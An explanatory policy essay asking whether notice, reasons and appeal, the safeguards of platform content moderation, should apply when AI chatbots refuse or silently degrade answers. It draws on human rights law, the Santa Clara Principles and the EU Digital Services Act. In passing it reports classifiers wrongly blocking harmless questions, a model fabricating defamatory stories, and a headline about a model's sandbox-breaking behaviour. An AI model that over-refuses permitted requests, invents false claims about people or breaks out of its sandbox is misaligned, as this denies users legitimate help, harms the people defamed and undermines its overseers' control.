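# Notice, reasons and appeal when an AI chatbot refuses: applying the safeguards of content moderation

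## How chatbots withhold answers, and where the safeguards come from

An AI chatbot is a program that uses a large language model to reply to what a user types. Its provider is the company that runs it or sells other businesses access to the underlying model. Providers do not let their chatbots answer everything. A refusal is a response that openly declines all or part of a request. Silent degradation occurs when a provider deliberately makes an answer worse without saying so.

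Social media companies have been restricting what people post for much longer than chatbot providers have been withholding answers, and human rights bodies and campaigners have worked out what those companies should do for the people affected. The companies should tell the user that they have restricted something (notice), name the rule they applied and explain how they came to apply it (a statement of reasons), and let someone other than the first decision-maker review the case and report the result (an appeal). These safeguards were written for posts and accounts, and it is an open question whether a chatbot provider owes the same to a user whose question goes unanswered.

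### Where an answer can stop

Suppose a pharmacy student asks a revision app why botulinum toxin, the active ingredient in Botox, paralyses muscles. The app runs on Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the AI company Anthropic, which describes its checks on a public help page.

Training, which took place long before the student typed anything, can lead the model to refuse. Developers show the model many requests together with good replies, some of which are refusals, and reward it for replies that fit their policy. The resulting tendency is spread across the model's numerical parameters, so there is no list of rules that a user or an engineer could look up afterwards. The refusal appears as ordinary text. A model trained this way would very likely answer a textbook question about Botox.

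The business behind the app can also limit what the model answers, through standing instructions usually called a system prompt. The model receives these instructions along with the student's message, but the student normally never sees them. If the instructions confine the app to organic chemistry, the model may refuse to answer the toxin question even though Anthropic has no objection to it.

A safety classifier can also block an answer. It is a separate program that flags requests or answers as belonging to a restricted category. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it described its classifiers as AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, they check every request to Fable 5 and 5.1 for offensive hacking techniques, much of the biology that could be used for both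 medicine and weapons, attempts to extract the model's abilities to train a rival, and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models. Toxicology falls within the biology category, so the student's question may be blocked. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a lecture handout the student uploaded could trigger a block even if the question would not. The block can come before the answer starts or partway through it.

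A legitimate request that a classifier wrongly flags is a false positive. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that it had tuned the system conservatively and would catch some harmless requests; the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a writer for Understanding AI described asking "What is protein?" in launch week and being switched to a weaker model, though the same question soon received a normal reply. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an August update had cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own testing, with everyday health and educational questions among those helped most. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the newer Fable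 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Both figures measure how often the system intervenes, not how often it does so wrongly.

Instead of refusing a flagged request, a provider may use fallback, which passes the request to a less capable model, with or without telling the user. In Anthropic's own apps, the system re-runs the request on an Opus model (Opus 5 for biology, Opus 4.8 for hacking techniques), shows a notice, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can turn automatic switching off. A block then pauses the conversation until they edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. Opus has its own safety systems, which may block the request again.

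The student, however, is using another developer's app, not Anthropic's. Businesses that use the model through its programming interface have to opt in to fallback and set it up themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a response with a stop reason to their software, and the app's developers decide what the student sees. That may well be a bland apology, and the same apology could also appear when a question is outside the app's subject or when the model withholds a reply because of its training.

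A model that withholds an answer may still have it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company offers the same underlying model under two names. Fable is available to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access to do beneficial work in those fields.

### Article 19 and the three-part test

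The argument that withholding information can be a human rights matter starts from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which 170 states had ratified according to David Kaye's *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2018). Kaye was then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. Article 19 protects the right to hold opinions without interference and the right to freedom of expression, which includes the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds" through any medium. A person who asks a chatbot a question is seeking information and hoping to receive it, whereas someone whose post is deleted by a platform loses a chance to impart it.

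The fullest guide to Article 19 is *General comment No. 34* (2011) by the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty. The Justice Initiative, in *UN Human Rights Committee* (2011), called the comment an authoritative interpretation of the article. The Committee reads the right to freedom of expression as covering expression on the internet and the freedom to receive ideas as well as express them.

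States may limit expression only if the limit passes the three-part test. It must have a basis in law. It must serve an aim on the article's closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals. And it must be necessary and proportionate.

A rule counts as law only if the public can access it, its wording is clear enough for people to know how to behave, and it doesn't give the officials who apply it unfettered discretion. Kaye adds that a restriction adopted in secret fails this test. To meet the necessity condition, the state must choose the least intrusive measure that would provide the protection. The Committee gives the example of a ban on advertising in one language, intended to protect another community's language. The ban fails if the state could protect that language without restricting anyone's expression. The state bears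 the burden of proof throughout. It must show the precise nature of the threat in the specific case and a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression and the threat, so a general statement that a subject is dangerous is not enough.

One part of the general comment comes quite close to the student's situation. Article 19 also gives people a right of access to information that public bodies hold, and the Committee says that authorities should give reasons for any refusal and that states should provide appeals against both refusals and failures to respond. The idea that someone who withholds information should explain why and face a review is therefore already familiar in human rights law. The duty falls on public bodies, though the Committee says these may include other entities when they are "carrying out public functions".

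### What companies are responsible for

The Covenant binds only states. The Committee holds that they must protect people from private acts that would impair their freedom of expression, to the extent that the right can apply between private parties, but a provider that refuses a question does not itself breach the Covenant.

The main text for companies is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which the Human Rights Council endorsed that June. Under these principles, states have a duty to protect human rights, while companies have a responsibility to respect them, which means avoiding harm to people's rights and addressing harm in which they are involved. The document expressly creates no new obligations in international law, and its commentary leaves legal liability largely to national law. But the responsibility applies to every company, whatever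 its size, goes beyond compliance with local law, and persists where a government neglects its own obligations. A company's "activities" include omissions as well as actions, which is relevant when the complaint is that a company failed to supply something.

As part of this responsibility, a company that finds it has caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in one. The commentary mentions apologies, restitution, compensation and guarantees that the harm will not recur. To catch problems early, companies should also set up or join a grievance mechanism, which is any routine process for raising complaints and seeking redress. People need not allege a human rights abuse to use it. The Guiding Principles set eight tests for whether such a mechanism is effective. It should be legitimate, accessible, predictable (with a known procedure and an indicative time frame for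 each stage), equitable, transparent about both individual cases and its overall performance, compatible with human rights, and used to learn how to prevent later harm. If the company runs the mechanism, it should also be based on dialogue with the people it serves.

The Guiding Principles do not compel companies to do any of this. Kaye observed in 2018 that few internet companies applied human rights principles in their operations, and that most of those that did considered only how to respond to government demands. He argued that companies should adopt the principles because of the companies' overwhelming role in public life.

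### The Santa Clara Principles

The Guiding Principles apply to mines and garment factories as well as websites. In May 2018, alongside a series of conferences on content moderation in the United States, a coalition of organisations, advocates and academics published a short set of demands specifically for online platforms. They called it the Santa Clara Principles, after the Californian city where the group had first met. Under these principles, companies should publish the numbers of posts they removed and accounts they suspended, give each affected user notice and a reason, and offer a timely appeal.

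The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Santa Clara Principles Open Consultation Report* (2021) records that twelve major companies, including Apple, Facebook and Twitter, had endorsed the principles by 2019, but only Reddit had fully implemented them. The coalition's history of the principles gives three reasons for revising them. First, few people had taken part in the drafting, and allies, particularly in the Global South, objected that platforms were investing more in transparency and due process for some communities than for others. Second, platforms had begun using subtler measures as well as deletion. Third, during the COVID-19 pandemic many platforms relied more on automated moderation, and some suspended appeals. After a consultation that drew nearly thirty detailed submissions from roughly eighteen countries, fourteen organisations issued a second version in 2021.

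The revised Santa Clara Principles define "content" as user-generated content, paid or unpaid, including advertising. They define "action" as any enforcement step a company takes against a user's content or account for breaking its rules. This includes removal, suspension and algorithmic downranking, where the platform's software makes a post less prominent and the author may never notice. Most respondents wanted the coalition behind the principles to cover autocomplete and recommendation systems too, but it left them out as unworkable because they act so often and in such varied contexts. The coalition said it designed the document to help companies meet their human rights responsibilities and to help advocates in their work, not as a template for regulation.

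Under the revised text, companies of every size should publish clear rules with examples, deal with users in the users' own language, disclose any state involvement in a decision, and rely on automated tools only when they are confident enough that the tools are accurate. The detailed standards on Numbers, Notice and Appeal are for the largest or most mature companies, but smaller ones can use them as guidance.

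Under Numbers, a company should publish the following, by category of rule and, if available, by country or region:

- how many pieces of content it acted on and how many accounts it suspended;
- how many appeals it received;
- how many appeals succeeded and how many failed;
- the same results for content that automated detection had flagged first;
- how many posts and accounts it restored unprompted after recognising its own error;
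- hate speech enforcement by targeted group, where the group is apparent;
- removals and restrictions during crises such as a pandemic or violent conflict.

The coalition wants companies to report, for each country, how many government demands they received, who made them, whether a court backed them, how many led to action, whether each alleged a breach of law or of company rules, and on which of those grounds the company acted. Companies should also consider reporting how many flags they receive, by source and alleged violation, and how many they trace to bots. The coalition also wants to know when and how companies use automation, for which kinds of content and by what criteria, with how much human oversight, and how accurate the tools are over time and across languages and content categories. It asks companies to report appeal results by format and type of violation, and to give details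 of any role they play in industry databases of known prohibited files. Companies should publish all this regularly, ideally every quarter, in an open and machine-readable format.

Notice is the one heading under which the drafters wrote "must" for the company's basic obligation. Every user against whom a company acts must learn the reason, with exceptions (spam and malware, for instance) that the company spells out in its rules. The notice should contain:

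- a link, an excerpt or other information that identifies the content;
- the specific clause of the rules that the content broke;
- how the company came to detect and remove it, whether through other users, trusted flaggers, automated detection or a legal complaint;
- the part any state actor played, by name unless the law forbids it, and the provision of local law where that was the ground.

The notice should come promptly, in the language of the post or of the user's interface, and in a form the user can still access after losing the account. It should explain how to appeal, including any time limits, and how to reach support. People who flag content should get a log of their reports and the outcomes. Where appropriate, the company should also notify others concerned, such as group administrators, and leave a notice where the removed content was.

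Appeal covers removals, suspensions, decisions to leave flagged content up, and any other action that affects a user's human rights. Companies should give priority to the most severe restrictions. An adequate appeal has these elements:

- a clear and accessible process, with a timeline and a way to track progress;
- review by one or more human beings who had no part in the initial decision;
- reviewers who know the language and cultural context of the content;
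- a chance for the user to submit further information;
- notification of the result, with enough reasoning for the user to understand it.

Companies should consider a faster track for urgent cases, such as political content during an election. The coalition says review by an independent body may become important in the long term.

### What Kaye asked of companies

Kaye's report, A/HRC/38/35, is dated April 2018, a month before the first Santa Clara text, and the coalition later described its work as consistent with his. He took the three-part test, which binds states, and asked companies to write its standards into their own terms of service. A company's rules, which take the place of law, need to be specific enough for users to predict with reasonable certainty what will break them. Where a state would have to prove necessity, a company should disclose data and examples that let outsiders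 judge how narrowly it tailors its restrictions. He accepted that a company may consider the size, structure and distinctive functions of its platform when it weighs what is necessary and proportionate.

He found that companies often did not notify users, and that the notifications they did send typically gave only the action taken and a generic ground. He argued that this secrecy interferes with people's ability to challenge decisions. He also noted that a platform that explains its general approach well can rely somewhat less on individual notices, while an opaque one has to tailor each notice to the case. Unlike the coalition, he did not list what a notice should contain.

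The usual objection to appeals is cost, since a large platform makes an enormous number of decisions. Kaye proposed sharing the burden through ombudsman programmes, for one company or a whole industry, and in particular through an independent "social media council" modelled on the press councils that hear complaints against newspapers. It would hear individual complaints that met certain criteria and gather public feedback on recurrent problems such as over-removal in one subject area. Kaye also went further than the coalition on remedies. Putting a post back may not be enough if its removal lost someone money or damaged their reputation, so he wanted remedies to range from reinstatement and acknowledgment to settlements. He warned that legislatures and courts might have to intervene if companies continued to provide no remedies.

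The report's nearest equivalent to Numbers is what Kaye called decisional transparency. He said companies should explain how automation, human moderators and flaggers each affect the enforcement of their terms, and should build a kind of case law, a detailed repository of decisions and examples that would show users how the rules work in practice. He also wanted rigorous audits of automated tools, and input from users and civil society in developing them.

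Kaye, like the coalition, defined moderation as a process that companies apply to user-generated content. He wrote mainly about states and social media companies, but he meant his analysis to apply to all relevant actors in the information and communications technology sector.

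## Deciding whether the safeguards are owed for refusals

Kaye and the Santa Clara coalition both wrote about user-generated content. A chatbot's answer is not user-generated, so a provider that refuses a question breaks neither set of standards. Whether providers should still offer notice, reasons and appeal depends on what these safeguards do for people on a platform, and on whether someone whose question is refused needs the same things.

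### What the safeguards protect on a platform

The safeguards most obviously protect the speaker. Someone whose post is removed loses the post, its readers and sometimes the income it brought in. Notice lets the author know the post is gone, reasons show what to change, and an appeal may restore it. A student loses nothing of this kind when a chatbot refuses to explain why botulinum toxin paralyses muscles. But plenty of people ask chatbots to write things for them, such as a speech or a complaint to a landlord. If the chatbot refuses, their message may come out late, badly written or not at all. They lose the chatbot's help but are still free to write the message themselves. A copywriter who turns down a job does the client much the same harm and isn't expected to offer an appeal.

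Audiences have an interest too. Most people who would have read a deleted post never learn that it existed, and the safeguards do little for them beyond the marker that the coalition wants companies to leave in its place. With a chatbot, the audience is the person typing, who knows what they wanted to learn and that they didn't get an answer. A refusal therefore affects the listener more directly than a takedown does, but it leaves less of a public trace. Followers may notice that a well-known account has gone quiet, but a chatbot can refuse ten thousand people on the same subject without any of them learning about the others.

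Appeals also correct mistakes, but whether they could do so for a chatbot depends on what produced the refusal. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of moderation and censorship by AI providers, sorts refusals into error messages, canned replies (recognisable because clearly different prompts get identical text) and replies newly generated by the model. It assumes that error messages and canned replies come directly from a moderation rule, commonly enforced by a safety classifier. Such refusals resemble a platform's takedowns, because a reviewer can ask whether the rule fitted the case. A generated refusal is harder to review. The model samples its text probabilistically, so the same question may succeed on a second try, and a reviewer who reversed the refusal would be overturning one random result. Correcting the underlying error would mean changing the model's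 general tendency to refuse, which only the developer can do.

The safeguards also expose state pressure. The coalition wants companies to name any state actor behind a removal, because a government can otherwise silence people through a company's rules and leave no order for a court to examine. Chatbot providers face the same pressure. Mchangama's *Don't Jawbone AI Companies* ("jawboning" means leaning on companies informally) describes a US Senate hearing at which a Google executive said that language models sometimes generate false information. Google's Gemma model had fabricated defamatory stories about Senator Marsha Blackburn, who told the company to "shut it down". The next day Google disabled consumer access to Gemma. Google had its own reason to act, since the stories were false, and the timing does not prove that it acted because of the senator's demand. That uncertainty shows why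 users might want to know the reason. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, objects to a letter from an official, Andrew Bailey, which it reads as warning every developer that one politically sensitive answer could bring a government investigation. Bailey had represented Missouri in a lawsuit accusing the Biden administration of pressing social media companies to remove COVID-19 content.

The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* connects this concern to the three-part test. The requirement that a restriction have a basis in law is partly procedural and reflects ideas of notice and transparency. Of the four interests, exposing state pressure applies most fully to refusals. A chatbot user has no copy of the answer that the provider would have allowed a month earlier, whereas an author whose post vanishes knows what it contained.

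### The right to receive an answer

The argument for extending the safeguards depends heavily on the listener's side of Article 19, the right to seek and receive information. In an introduction on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Evelyn Aswad, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, describes an American debate over whether the First Amendment protects AI outputs. Some scholars say it does, at the very least through users' rights to receive information and to create their own speech, and others disagree. *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (Aswad, 2026) argues that the global standard protects people's right to seek and receive information of any kind, including AI outputs, and that someone who shares an output as part of their own speech also exercises the right to impart information. Governments that restrict outputs must therefore meet the standard's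 conditions for limiting expression, and companies that provide general-purpose AI services should respect freedom of expression in their operations.

Her reference to general-purpose services is sensible, since nobody expects an organic chemistry revision app to discuss elections. Her argument does not require the chatbot to have rights or a human to have written the answer.

Bassini (2025), in *Speech without a Speaker*, reaches a similar position by comparing American law with Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to receive and impart information. In one of his examples, *Cengiz v Turkey*, the Turkish authorities had blocked all of YouTube to stop access to ten web pages, and some law professors complained that this interfered with their right to receive information. The order had not targeted them, but the European Court of Human Rights accepted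 them as victims and found the block incompatible with Article 10. Bassini concludes that a measure limiting what generative AI can output could, in theory, face the same review.

These arguments are strongest against states, and applying them to a provider's own refusal takes a further step. In *Cengiz*, the state blocked the professors' access to videos that people had uploaded for others to watch. When a provider declines to answer, the source itself is unwilling, and a right to receive information does not ordinarily oblige an unwilling private source to speak. Providers can argue that a refusal is only an unwilling source declining to speak. That argument is stronger when the refusal comes from training, because there may be no finished answer to withhold, and weaker when a classifier intervenes. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so the company has evidently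 built a model that can answer and then decided who may have the answer. That looks more like interference, even though the same company owns both the model and the classifier.

In *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (2026), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the University of Ottawa philosopher Étienne Brown imagines two laws. One bans the sale of chatbots that fail safety benchmarks, for instance by giving detailed instructions for building weapons. The other bans the sale of chatbots unless the developer can show that they are politically unbiased and reflect a diversity of viewpoints. Neither law restricts what people can type, so it is not obvious whose freedom of expression they could violate. Brown sets the chatbots aside, citing philosophers who doubt that something without consciousness can hold moral rights, and he leaves the companies' claim unresolved. He argues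 that users have the clearest claim to speech rights, which many people understand to include seeking and receiving information.

Brown draws on the philosopher Rubén Marciel to explain what the right to information is for. Citizens have an interest in being well informed, so that they can advance their own views competently, and in their fellow citizens being well informed, so that others do not push harmful or unjust policies. These interests support two opposed readings of the right. Under the laissez-faire reading, the government should leave the information market alone, and both laws violate the right, although weightier interests might justify the safety law. Under the positive-duty reading, the government should intervene to improve what citizens can learn, and the right may require both laws. Brown does not choose between the readings, but he concludes that a chatbot user's free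 speech interests can suffer even when nobody prevents the user from speaking.

He writes about regulation and does not discuss what a provider owes someone it turns away, but the two readings bear on that question. A law requiring providers to explain refusals fits easily with the positive-duty reading. A defender of laissez-faire would distrust such a law but could still welcome a provider that explained its refusals voluntarily, since a market in information works badly when customers cannot tell what a product leaves out.

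The Council of Europe, the 46-state organisation behind the European Convention, comes closer to endorsing the analogy outright. Its media committee adopted the *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* in December 2025. Paragraph 26 says that filters and guardrails in AI tools "can amount to content moderation", and that they may become undue influence, manipulation or, at worst, censorship if developers do not design them appropriately and proportionately.

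The *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026), prepared for the organisation's Committee of Ministers, keeps that paragraph, then warns that moderation can be too broad as well as too weak. It says harm is particularly likely where moderation is automated, lacks human oversight, and misses differences of language and culture or a context such as parody. It refers readers to the organisation's earlier note on content moderation, whose principles include transparency, proportionality, safeguards against over-compliance and independent review. The organisation is applying principles it developed for platforms to AI systems.

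Its recommendations are addressed mainly to governments and cover the whole system more than the single refusal. Risk assessments should leave an auditable record that includes the justification for safeguards, and developers and states should check a proposed safeguard for over-restriction before introducing it. The public should have accessible explanations of how the systems and their safeguards work. On redress, governments should ensure effective remedies for people whose freedom of expression the design or use of generative AI unduly restricts, and help them obtain evidence. The possible remedies include:

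- a meaningful explanation of how the technology was used;
- help in reaching ombudspersons, human rights bodies and courts;
- powers for regulators to suspend a product until its maker corrects it;
- access to alternative products, possibly with public funding;
- collective redress for harms to society;
- letting users stop using the product, which most of them could presumably do already.

Of the items on this list, the explanation is closest to a statement of reasons. The recommendations do not include having a provider notify a user that it has withheld a particular answer, or hear the user's appeal. They support the premise that filtering answers is a form of moderation, but leave open how much of the platform procedure should therefore apply.

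### What is different about a refusal

Unlike a platform that removes a post, a provider that refuses a request takes nothing down. When the user wants a fact, the case for safeguards therefore has to rest on the right to receive information. The difference is less clear when the user is composing a text. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy and Technology told a US court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot's output can reflect the expressive choices of its users as well as its developers. The Council of Europe suggests criteria for deciding whether AI-assisted expression deserves the same protection as human expression, including whether an individual directed the work and how far the output reflects what that person intended. By those criteria, a letter drafted from the user's own notes is largely the user's expression, while an encyclopedia-style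 answer about toxins is not. Refusing to draft the letter therefore interrupts speech that the user has already begun.

A chatbot user also sees an open refusal at once, whereas someone who posts on a platform may not discover for weeks that the software has stopped showing the post to anyone. Platforms need a duty of notice partly because of that delay. But the user cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the model, a classifier or the app's own instructions caused it. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), from the Oversight Board, the body that Facebook set up to hear appeals against its moderation, warns that refusals take many forms and may confuse users. If the chatbot silently degrades its answer instead of refusing, this difference from platforms disappears, because the user receives an answer and has no reason to suspect that anything was withheld.

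Chatbot users can work around a refusal more easily than authors can work around moderation. They can reword the question or try another chatbot, while authors who change platforms leave their followers behind. Rewording is easier for fluent and patient users, and it works when the phrasing caused the refusal but does little when the provider has restricted the whole subject.

Switching chatbots after a refusal helps only if the other chatbot has different rules. Generative AI reaches more than a billion people, according to Tech Policy Press' *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression*, and in 2025 looking for information became its leading use across six countries, including Argentina, France and Japan. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a free-expression think tank, describes it spreading into email, word processors, social media and search engines. A provider's restrictions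 can spread with its model, so someone who changes apps may meet the same block under a different brand, and someone whose word processor will not finish a paragraph may not know whose rule stopped it. The Council of Europe finds that market power is most concentrated among the makers of the underlying models, and that users are locked in because they cannot easily take their history to a rival product.

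According to the same document, smaller specialised models and open-source ones ease the concentration somewhat, so dependence is a matter of degree. It matters most when the main providers refuse the same things. When they differ, switching is a good remedy for many people, but they still need notice telling them that the refusal came from one company's rule, and which company it was.

Finally, a provider may claim the output as its own speech and argue that freedom to speak includes freedom to decline. American law gives this some support. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, as Brown recounts, the Supreme Court reasoned that platforms make protected expressive choices when they use their standards to decide what a feed will display. Brown thinks that training a chatbot to recommend professional help to suicidal users is at least as expressive. The EFF gives the example of human raters told to reward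 answers that agree with the scientific consensus on climate change. But Brown also notes that expressive conduct normally has to convey a message that an audience would recognise, and he doubts that users see a policy against spam that way. *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025), a paper on generative AI and the First Amendment, calls the status of AI outputs unsettled. Bassini finds that providers fit neither of the usual legal categories, because they do more than host other people's content but lack an editor's knowledge and control of the output.

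The claim that a refusal is the provider's own expression could matter a great deal in a lawsuit over a statute that compelled explanations. It has less bearing on what providers should do voluntarily, because the First Amendment restrains governments, while the UN Guiding Principles are addressed to companies directly. Under the reasoning in *NetChoice*, a platform's removals are also its own expression, yet campaigners still ask platforms for notice and appeals.

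### Whether case-by-case review suits the problem

Even if refusals engage these interests, individual procedures may be a poor way to protect them. Evelyn Douek, a scholar at Stanford Law School, thinks these procedures work badly on social media, where they began. *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) argues that most regulators and academics picture moderation as a court system, with company rules as the legislation and moderators as the judges, and so conclude that users need the rights that litigants have. Given the scale and speed of online speech, Douek says, this produces "accountability theatre". She would treat moderation as mass administration and regulate the choices that companies make before any case arises. Her earlier article *Governing Online Speech* (2021) described platforms already moving away from letting the interest in each post override other interests and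 towards balancing interests across the system.

In a 2022 podcast interview with Justin Hendrix on *The Sunday Show*, Douek estimated that Facebook had made about 300,000 removal decisions since they had started talking. No procedure will get all of those right, so a company has to decide which kind of mistake it prefers. Early in the pandemic, for example, Facebook's ban on mask advertisements caught volunteer mask makers. Enforcing it less strictly would have spared them but let through more advertisements for masks that might be counterfeit. Douek sees no evidence that giving users more information and more time to argue makes decisions more accurate, and she wants data before accepting that human reviewers do better than software.

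Appeals also come from a skewed group of people. In one quarterly report, the Oversight Board said it had received twenty times as many appeals from people whose own content Facebook had removed as from people who wanted someone else's content removed. People care more about their own content, and Douek saw no reason to think that Facebook was twenty times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up.

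The skew would be worse with chatbots. A user can complain about a refusal, but the people a dangerous answer might hurt never see the conversation. A provider that adjusted its rules in response to appeals would hear only from refused users, and would probably keep loosening the rules.

Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replies that scholars have described moderation as a system for two decades and that the court-like picture is largely Douek's own construction. She agrees that the problems are systemic but argues that nobody can understand the system without looking at the individual decisions within it. Her account of Facebook's early moderation also gives a practical reason to keep individual review, since the automated filters changed regularly in response to human review of posts that users had flagged. She also fears that choosing between systems and cases would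 undo procedural protections that advocates worked hard to win.

Her reply shows that individual cases matter, but not that every complainant needs a ruling. A provider could learn a lot from a well-chosen sample of complaints.

Douek's objection also applies more strongly to appeals than to notice or reasons. Human review of every disputed refusal would be slow and expensive, but once a classifier has flagged a request, telling the user so takes only a line of text. Visible refusals also help outsiders find the systemic faults that worry her. The Understanding AI writer who asked "What is protein?" could report the switch to a weaker model because it was visible. Naming the rule takes somewhat more work, because the provider must have a rule clear enough to name. State pressure may need a remedy that acts before a request is refused. Douek suggests separating the people who enforce a platform's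 rules from colleagues with other incentives, such as those who lobby governments. At an AI company, that separation could prevent interference that a notice would at best record.

### A flyer, a dose and a weapon

The arguments support different safeguards for different requests, as three examples show.

| Request | Main interest | Notice | Reasons | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest flyer | The user's own speech; exposure of state pressure | Yes | The rule applied and any state involvement | By a person, quickly |
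| Medication dose | Reliable information in time | Yes, with somewhere else to ask | Brief | Of the pattern of refusals |
| Weapon recipe | Protection of other people; correction of mistaken flags | Yes | The general category | Only of whether the request belonged in the category |

Suppose an organiser asks a chatbot to turn a page of notes into a flyer for Saturday's march against a new policing law, and the chatbot declines. Refusals most resemble takedowns in cases like this, because the organiser is trying to speak, other people would read the flyer, and a government might prefer that nobody read it. It would also be hard to show a direct and immediate connection between the flyer and a threat, as the Human Rights Committee requires states to do.

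A full statement of reasons would name the rule behind the refusal, and that rule may be poor. *AI Usage Policies Should Be Aligned with International Human Rights Law*, a 2026 position paper, calls such policies a form of private speech governance. It assessed eight leading providers' public policies on disinformation, as they stood on 21 January 2026, against Article 19, and found vague prohibitions, thin accounts of the harm in question and little about less restrictive alternatives. Having to quote the rule to the organiser would give a company some incentive to write a better one.

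The case for review is weaker than the case for giving reasons, because the organiser can write the flyer by hand before any reviewer replies. But the comparison with a copywriter doesn't rule review out, because copywriters work independently, while a few providers supply the models inside many products. A provider's mistaken rule about political flyers therefore affects a great many organisers, and a quick human decision on one case can correct it for the rest.

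A parent might ask at two in the morning how much paracetamol a child of a certain weight can have. The information is lawful and comes with the medicine, but the leaflet may be missing, and a refusal could do harm if the parent then guesses. The same question could come from someone planning an overdose, so the provider has a legitimate reason for care. Either person is better off if the chatbot says plainly that it will not give a dose and refers them to a pharmacist or a medical helpline. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that earlier studies found users generally prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives to bare denials. An appeal that takes a day would come too late for this parent. A button for reporting the refusal might help later users, if somebody at the company looks for patterns in the reports. Silent degradation would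 be the worst response, because the parent might act on a deliberately vague or incomplete answer.

The right to receive information still applies when a user asks for instructions to make a nerve agent, but protecting other people's lives is a strong ground for limiting it, and Brown accepts that safety may justify restrictions that would otherwise violate the right. The provider should still tell the user that it is refusing. Giving the general category does little harm, but a detailed account of what triggered the filter could help someone get past it. A reviewer does not need to reconsider whether this user should have the instructions.

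The decision to treat a request as one for a weapon recipe may need review. Douek argues that tolerance for error should vary with the risk, and a provider can reasonably accept more false positives around nerve agents than around flyers. The people wrongly refused are likely to be students, chemists and historians with ordinary questions. The pharmacy student who asked about Botox needs a way to tell the provider that the question was not about a weapon, but has no use for an appeal against the ban on weapon recipes.

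## Checking what the law already requires

Human rights standards let a provider decide what it owes a user whose question it refuses, but some statutes may remove that choice. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the natural one to check first, because it requires social media platforms to provide notice, reasons and appeal, and because the EU has now applied part of it to a chatbot.

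### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA covers intermediary services, which carry or store information for other people. A hosting service stores information "provided by, and at the request of, a recipient of the service", meaning a user. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads users' information to the public, as a social network does. The Act defines search engines separately.

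Article 17 applies to hosting services of any size. In the adopted text, which the Council of the European Union published, they owe users "a clear and specific statement of reasons" for certain restrictions. The duty arises when the company acts because it considers "information provided by the recipient of the service" to be illegal or in breach of its terms. Four kinds of restriction count:

- making specific items less visible, by removal or demotion for example;
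- stopping payments;
- "suspension or termination of the provision of the service in whole or in part";
- suspending or closing the account.

The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it and any use of automation. It must also cite the law or contract term, explain why the user's information breaches it, and explain how the user can seek redress. The company does not have to provide a statement if it has no electronic contact details for the user, which would exclude many people who use a chatbot without logging in.

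Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, and small firms are exempt unless the EU has designated them as very large. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, so software alone cannot make it. Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide and cannot bind either side. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. The user can go to court at any stage.

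### Whose information is it?

All three articles protect information that the user provided. A chatbot user can lose several different things, and the answer varies with each.

The prompt is the easiest to fit into the Act. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that users provide their prompts and implicitly ask ChatGPT to store them, since a conversation cannot continue without a record of what came before. On that view, ChatGPT is a hosting service for prompts. But a refusal normally leaves the prompt in the user's chat history, so the provider has not made it any less visible.

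The user's best argument is that a provider suspends the service "in part" when it blocks a question. A conversation that stays paused until the user edits a message fits those words fairly well. A one-line refusal does not, because the user can immediately ask something else, and legislators are unlikely to have wanted a statement of reasons for every question a chatbot declines.

A second obstacle is that Article 17 applies only if the provider acted because the prompt was illegal or broke its terms. A student who asks why botulinum toxin paralyses muscles has broken no rule, and a classifier that blocks the question does so as a precaution. The student therefore has a weaker claim under Article 17 than someone the provider accuses of misconduct, which is a strange result for a law meant to protect users from mistakes.

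A generated answer fits the DSA's definition of hosting badly. Lorente and Gardhouse concede that outputs do not meet it, and they quote the objection by Philipp Hacker and colleagues that the model, not the user, produces the text. An answer that the provider never delivered fits even less well. The Act's definition of content moderation has the same limit, since it covers information "provided by recipients of the service". The Council of Europe may be right that guardrails can amount to content moderation, but the DSA uses the term more narrowly.

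If the definition were stretched, users might also lose a legal claim over harmful answers, even if they gained an explanation for refused ones. Under Article 6, a hosting service is not liable for users' illegal content if it does not know about the content or removes it promptly after finding out. Stan (2026) points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that a model's output is third-party material. That would have given OpenAI, ChatGPT's provider, a claim to this protection.

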